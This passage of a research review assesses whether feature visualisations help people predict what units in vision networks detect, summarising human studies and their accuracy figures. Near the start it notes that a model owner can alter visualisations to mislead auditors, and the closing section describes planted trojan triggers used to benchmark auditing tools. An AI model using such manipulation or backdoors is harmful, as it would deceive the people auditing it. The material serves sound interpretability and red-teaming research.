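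The theorems' limits also apply to dataset examples. The photographs that excite a unit most would pass the similarity test, since they are natural images, but they too come from the top of the unit's range. Two functions can agree on their five or ten strongest inputs and differ widely elsewhere. Measurements between the extremes are more useful. A single measurement at x = 0.8 distinguishes x from x²⁰, and the tuning curves for the curve detectors contain many such measurements. Images at several levels of activation, such as those Zhou and colleagues sampled, can serve the same purpose.

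The causal-link argument from the Circuits articles is compatible with all of this, but it does not let us predict how the filter will respond to a photograph that contains only part of the pattern, or the same pattern at a tenth of its strength.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images, but their direct evidence from unaltered networks covers only ten class outputs of one 2014 architecture and one method from 2017. A class output depends on every earlier layer, whereas a unit in conv2d2 or mixed3a has only a few layers beneath it and fewer routes by which an image could reach it. The curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors also passed independent tests on photographs or drawn images. The similarity test would be easy to adapt to such units by comparing how the layers below respond to each unit's optimised image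 and to the photographs that excite it.

Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualisation useful for exploration, but advise against using it to confirm a hypothesis. They recommend combining it with other methods, such as dataset examples, and running the similarity test on every new visualisation method. They also showed that a model's owner can alter the visualisations while barely changing the model's ordinary behaviour, so an outside auditor should not rely on them.

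## Experiments with people who read the images

Geirhos and colleagues proved that an optimised image can fail to reveal how a unit behaves, but they did not show how often this happens with units that networks learn. Other researchers have tested this by showing people the images and asking them to predict a unit's behaviour or describe what it detects.

### Choosing the photograph that excites a unit

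Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first such test on units inside a network in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. On each trial, a participant saw two photographs, one that strongly excited a unit of InceptionV1 and one from the bottom of the unit's range, and had to pick the one that strongly excited it. For reference, the screen also showed nine images with very high activation and nine with very low. These were either optimised images, made with the 2017 method and the diversity term, or dataset examples. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

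Ten people who knew convolutional networks took the first test, which covered 45 units. They chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with photographs. Without any images to help, they were close to chance. Photographs also made them more confident and sped up their correct answers by 3.7 seconds on average.

Guesses are right half the time, so these figures overstate how often people know the answer. If someone knows the answer on a share k of the trials and guesses on the rest, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1. By this simple model, participants knew the answer on 64% of trials with optimised images and 84% with photographs.

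A second experiment tested 23 people on other units, and 13 of them had no experience with such networks. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues repeated the basic comparison online with 260 crowd workers, 130 for each kind of image, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021).

| Experiment | Images to help | Accuracy with optimised images | Accuracy with photographs |
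|---|---|---|---|
| First, 10 people | Nine of high and nine of low activation | 82% | 92% |
| Second, 23 people | Nine of high and nine of low activation | 72% | 91% |
| Second, 23 people | One of high activation | 64% | 73% |
| Online repeat, 260 people | As in the first experiment | 65% | 84% |

Publications often print a single optimised image per unit. The second experiment suggests that one image is not enough, since 64% accuracy means that people knew the answer on only 28% of trials. Seeing the full set of images raised accuracy by 18 points for photographs but only 8 for optimised images.

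Experts did no better than beginners, which surprised the researchers. Units hand-picked as easy to interpret were only slightly easier than random ones. However, "expert" meant someone who had worked with or knew about convolutional networks, and participants judged each unit from one screen of images. The experiment didn't measure how well someone reads an image after months of studying one family of units, as Cammarata and colleagues did with the curve detectors.

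The test arguably favours dataset examples, because the two photographs to choose between are also natural images. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to explain how a network responds to natural images. They also tried to correct for the optimised images exciting the units about ten times as strongly as the dataset examples. When they stopped gradient ascent early enough to match the activations, the optimised images had little contrast and showed hardly anything meaningful.

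One unit in mixed3a seemed to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes. The photographs showed this clearly, but the direction of the lines looked random in the optimised images, so an image full of lines may not show which direction a unit prefers. The unclear images did not obviously hurt accuracy, since seven of ten people chose correctly with them and eight of ten with photographs. The researchers had expected optimised images to work best in early layers, where units detect simple patterns, but they found no such trend. They suspect that the diversity term and the standard settings made some of these images worse.

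Some units were hard to read from one kind of image and easy from the other. For a unit in mixed4d, four of ten people were right with optimised images and nine with photographs. For a unit in mixed5b, the numbers were reversed. These results might be a reason to show both kinds together, which the 2021 study tried in a different task.

### Covering part of a photograph

If the causal-link argument is right, optimised images should be better than photographs at separating features that usually occur together, such as a dog's eyes and the rest of its face. Zimmermann and colleagues designed their 2021 experiment to test this prediction.

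The experimenters made two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a unit and covered part of each with a plain square 40% as wide and as high as the image. In one copy, the square was where it reduced the unit's activation most, and in the other, it was where the activation stayed as high as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

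The test covered 18 units of InceptionV1, with 50 crowd workers for each kind of help. Chance was again 50%.

| Images to help | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine optimised images | 67% |
| Nine photographs, a mixture of both kinds, or photographs blurred outside the most important patch | 66–67% |

Optimised images helped a little, but no more than photographs, and mixing the two kinds didn't help more than using either alone. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers, so a lack of effort or expertise can't explain much of the result.

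People scored 60% without knowing anything about the unit. Two simple rules each gave 63%: always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible, and always choosing the copy whose square covered the more uniform area. Much of a reader's success can therefore come from general expectations about photographs. By the earlier formula, optimised images raised the share of trials on which people knew the answer from 20% to 34%.

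The squares were large and all the same size, so they could not isolate small features. People tended to be more accurate when the two squares had very different effects on the unit. A square also removes coarse shapes and fine texture together, so the experiment is a poor test of whether people can tell that a unit responds to speckle or fine stripes.

Better optimised images may help people more. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the same task with 174 online participants and three networks. Participants were significantly more likely to choose correctly with MACO images than with images made by the 2017 method. Another group saw no images. The comparison did not show whether MACO images are more useful than dataset examples.

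### Newer networks and weaker responses

Researchers had tuned the 2017 method mainly on InceptionV1, so Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested 767 units from nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. More than 1,900 crowd workers did the photograph-choosing task. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million learned weights and were trained on about one million to 400 million images. For each network, at least 63 people passed the checks on attention and effort, and 30 people judged each unit. The researchers adjusted the number of optimisation steps and the strength of the diversity term separately for each network.

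People who were shown photographs as a guide scored about 80% for every network, where chance was 50%. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Optimised images helped less than photographs in every network tested with both. The researchers made no optimised images for vision transformers because they found no generally accepted method.

People made significantly better predictions with optimised images from an adversarially trained ResNet50 than with those from an ordinary ResNet50. Of the other networks, only InceptionV1 had a comparable score. Engstrom and colleagues had judged by eye in 2019 that adversarially trained networks gave clearer images, and these results show that such images also help people make predictions. Photographs still helped far more.

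All these results come from the easiest version of the task, in which people choose between photographs from the two ends of a unit's activation range. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the 2023 experiment with less extreme photographs. They first took the strongly activating photograph from around the 99th percentile of activation and made the weakly activating one less extreme too. This small change reduced accuracy with optimised images to near chance. Accuracy with dataset examples also fell sharply, and it fell further when the photographs came from the 95th and 85th percentiles.

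Cammarata and colleagues warned that a unit may respond to a different pattern at lower activations, which would make the harder test unfair. The researchers looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found only one, which tapered off smoothly. This makes a sudden change of behaviour less likely, but a unit that responds to several patterns could also have a smooth distribution. Either way, the optimised images did not help people predict responses that were even slightly below the maximum.

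### Getting the right answer by elimination

Participants can choose the right photograph without understanding what the unit detects. For example, if the nine weakest images for a unit all show food, and one of the two photographs also shows food, a participant can reject that photograph because it resembles the weak images. Several participants in the first study said the weak images were important to their decisions.

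Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They replaced the strongest photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which give little information about what excites it. If the task required understanding the unit, people should then have scored 50%.

| Network | Accuracy with the strongest photographs (2023 study) | Accuracy with uninformative photographs in their place | People in the control |
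|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 83% | 60.0% | 62 |
| ViT-B/32, a vision transformer | 80% | 53.6% | 46 |

The transformer scored about 27 points above its control and ResNet50 about 23 points above its own, although the transformer's raw accuracy was lower. Small differences between networks in the 2023 study may therefore reflect how easily participants could eliminate the wrong answer. The control used only photographs, so it does not measure how much elimination contributed to the scores with optimised images.

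Elimination may also affect automated tests. According to the 2023 study, asking people about each of the roughly 7,000 units in InceptionV1 would have cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with a program that compares how similar images look. Its score correlates well with the human results, and an online companion to the paper, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, shows that it reproduces the ranking of the networks in the 2023 data. But if the program predicts human accuracy, it may also count success by elimination. A high score means that the right photograph is easy to pick, but a reader may still be unable to describe what the unit detects.

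### From a texture to a named object

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, used a generator network to make 100 images per unit for AlexNet, then asked people whether the images for a unit showed an object. For output units, people judged that the images showed objects in 71.2% of cases. Each output unit stands for a known class, so we would expect its images to show a recognisable object. A hidden unit has no such label, and an object in its image may come from the generator.

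The optimised image for one hidden unit in AlexNet looks like a lighthouse. To count as a lighthouse detector, the unit should respond to most lighthouses and to little else. Gale and colleagues recorded how hidden units responded to more than 700,000 photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. Even the most selective units missed many photographs of their preferred class, responded to many photographs of other classes, or both.

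The photographs that most excite a unit can give the same false impression. Suppose 50 of the top 60 show lamps, and the whole collection contains 1,000 photographs of lamps. The top 60 are 83% lamps, but a threshold that selects only those 60 captures just 5% of all the lamp photographs. Lowering the threshold captures more lamps but also other things.

A reader's expectations make such mistakes more likely. Imagine an optimised image of curved black-and-white stripes. It might come from a unit that responds to zebras or from one that responds to stripes on anything. Bayes' rule shows how much the image should change the reader's mind:

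odds after seeing the image = odds before × (probability of the image for a zebra unit / probability of the image for a stripe unit).

If a zebra unit and a stripe unit would produce the same stripes, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A reader who first thought the zebra unit was three times as likely should still think so. Their preference for "zebra" comes entirely from what they already believed, though the picture may feel like confirmation. People know that these networks learn to name objects, so they think of objects first. Curves can mislead in the same way. Unit 143 first looked like a dog's-head detector but seems to respond to fur.

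Colin and colleagues came close to measuring this problem in their main experiments in 2026. They used features that sparse autoencoders had found in six vision transformers. Two had learned from class labels, and the other four (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3) were foundation models, large models meant to be adapted to many tasks. For each feature, participants saw a MACO image, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and maps of where it was active in those photographs. Some then clicked where they thought the feature would be active in a new photograph. Others described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis included 377 people across the two tasks.

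In the table, a click score of 50 is chance and 100 is the best possible. The fit score uses CLIP to estimate how well a description matches patches from the nine photographs, with chance at 0.19. Agreement measures how similar people's descriptions of the same feature are.

| Network | Click score | Fit of description | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
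| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although these had the lowest click score and the lowest agreement. They confidently gave some features names that did not fit. A reader's confidence is therefore a poor sign that a name is right.

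Features that were active in a small part of the image were easier to locate and describe. Across the six networks, the rank correlation between the spatial concentration of activity and the click score was 0.91. A texture that covers most of an image may be harder to interpret because it gives the reader no particular place to look.

However, participants always saw the optimised image together with photographs and maps, so the study cannot show whether the optimised image itself helped or misled them. A description can also get a high fit score and still be wrong. If a feature responds to stripes but its nine strongest photographs all show zebras, "zebra" will fit them very well. High agreement doesn't rule out this mistake either, because people who share an expectation can all choose the same wrong name.

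In 2026, Zhou and colleagues collected ratings from four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, none of whom knew which method had made which images. The people and the models agreed that the EnergyDPS images showed the clearest shared concepts. These ratings have a similar limitation, because a set of images can show a clear concept even if that concept is not what activates the feature.

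None of these studies deliberately changed what the readers expected. A study could do this by showing two groups the same striped image, and telling one group that the network had learned to recognise animals and the other that it had learned to recognise fabrics. If the groups then predicted strong responses to different photographs, the difference would have to come from their expectations.

### Finding a trigger that someone planted

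Descriptions of ordinary units are hard to score because nobody knows for certain which description is correct. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a trojan, a hidden behaviour in which a particular pattern, called the trigger, makes the network give an output chosen in advance. Because they know the trigger, they can check whether a tool helps other people identify it. The test also resembles a practical use of feature visualisation, in which an auditor looks for a fault without knowing what it looks like.

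*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) introduced a benchmark of this kind with 12 trojans of three types. It first tested 16 attribution tools, which mark the parts of an image that affected the network's answer, on highlighting the trigger in images that contained it. It then tested seven existing synthesis tools, which, like feature visualisation, generate images from the network and so have to reproduce the trigger themselves. The synthesis tools scored higher the more their images helped people discover the trojan.

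The synthesis tools did better than the attribution tools even though they had less information, but they still had much room for improvement. The researchers added two new tools that built on the most successful technique, for a total of nine synthesis tools.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up competition in which entrants submitted new methods for helping crowd workers identify trojans in convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The report presents four entries and a new record on the 2023 benchmark, but Casper and colleagues conclude that it remains difficult to help people diagnose trojans reliably with such tools.

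People may score low in this test because the generated image does not contain the trigger, or because it contains a version they fail to recognise. To tell which, researchers could show people the real trigger beside several alternatives and ask which one the image resembles most. If people still choose wrongly, the image probably does not contain the trigger.

A trojan's trigger may also be easier to identify than what an ordinary unit responds to. The network was trained to connect one pattern with one answer, whereas an ordinary unit may respond to several patterns to different degrees. People can also report a trigger more easily if it has a familiar name, which fine speckle or a grating of a particular frequency usually lacks.
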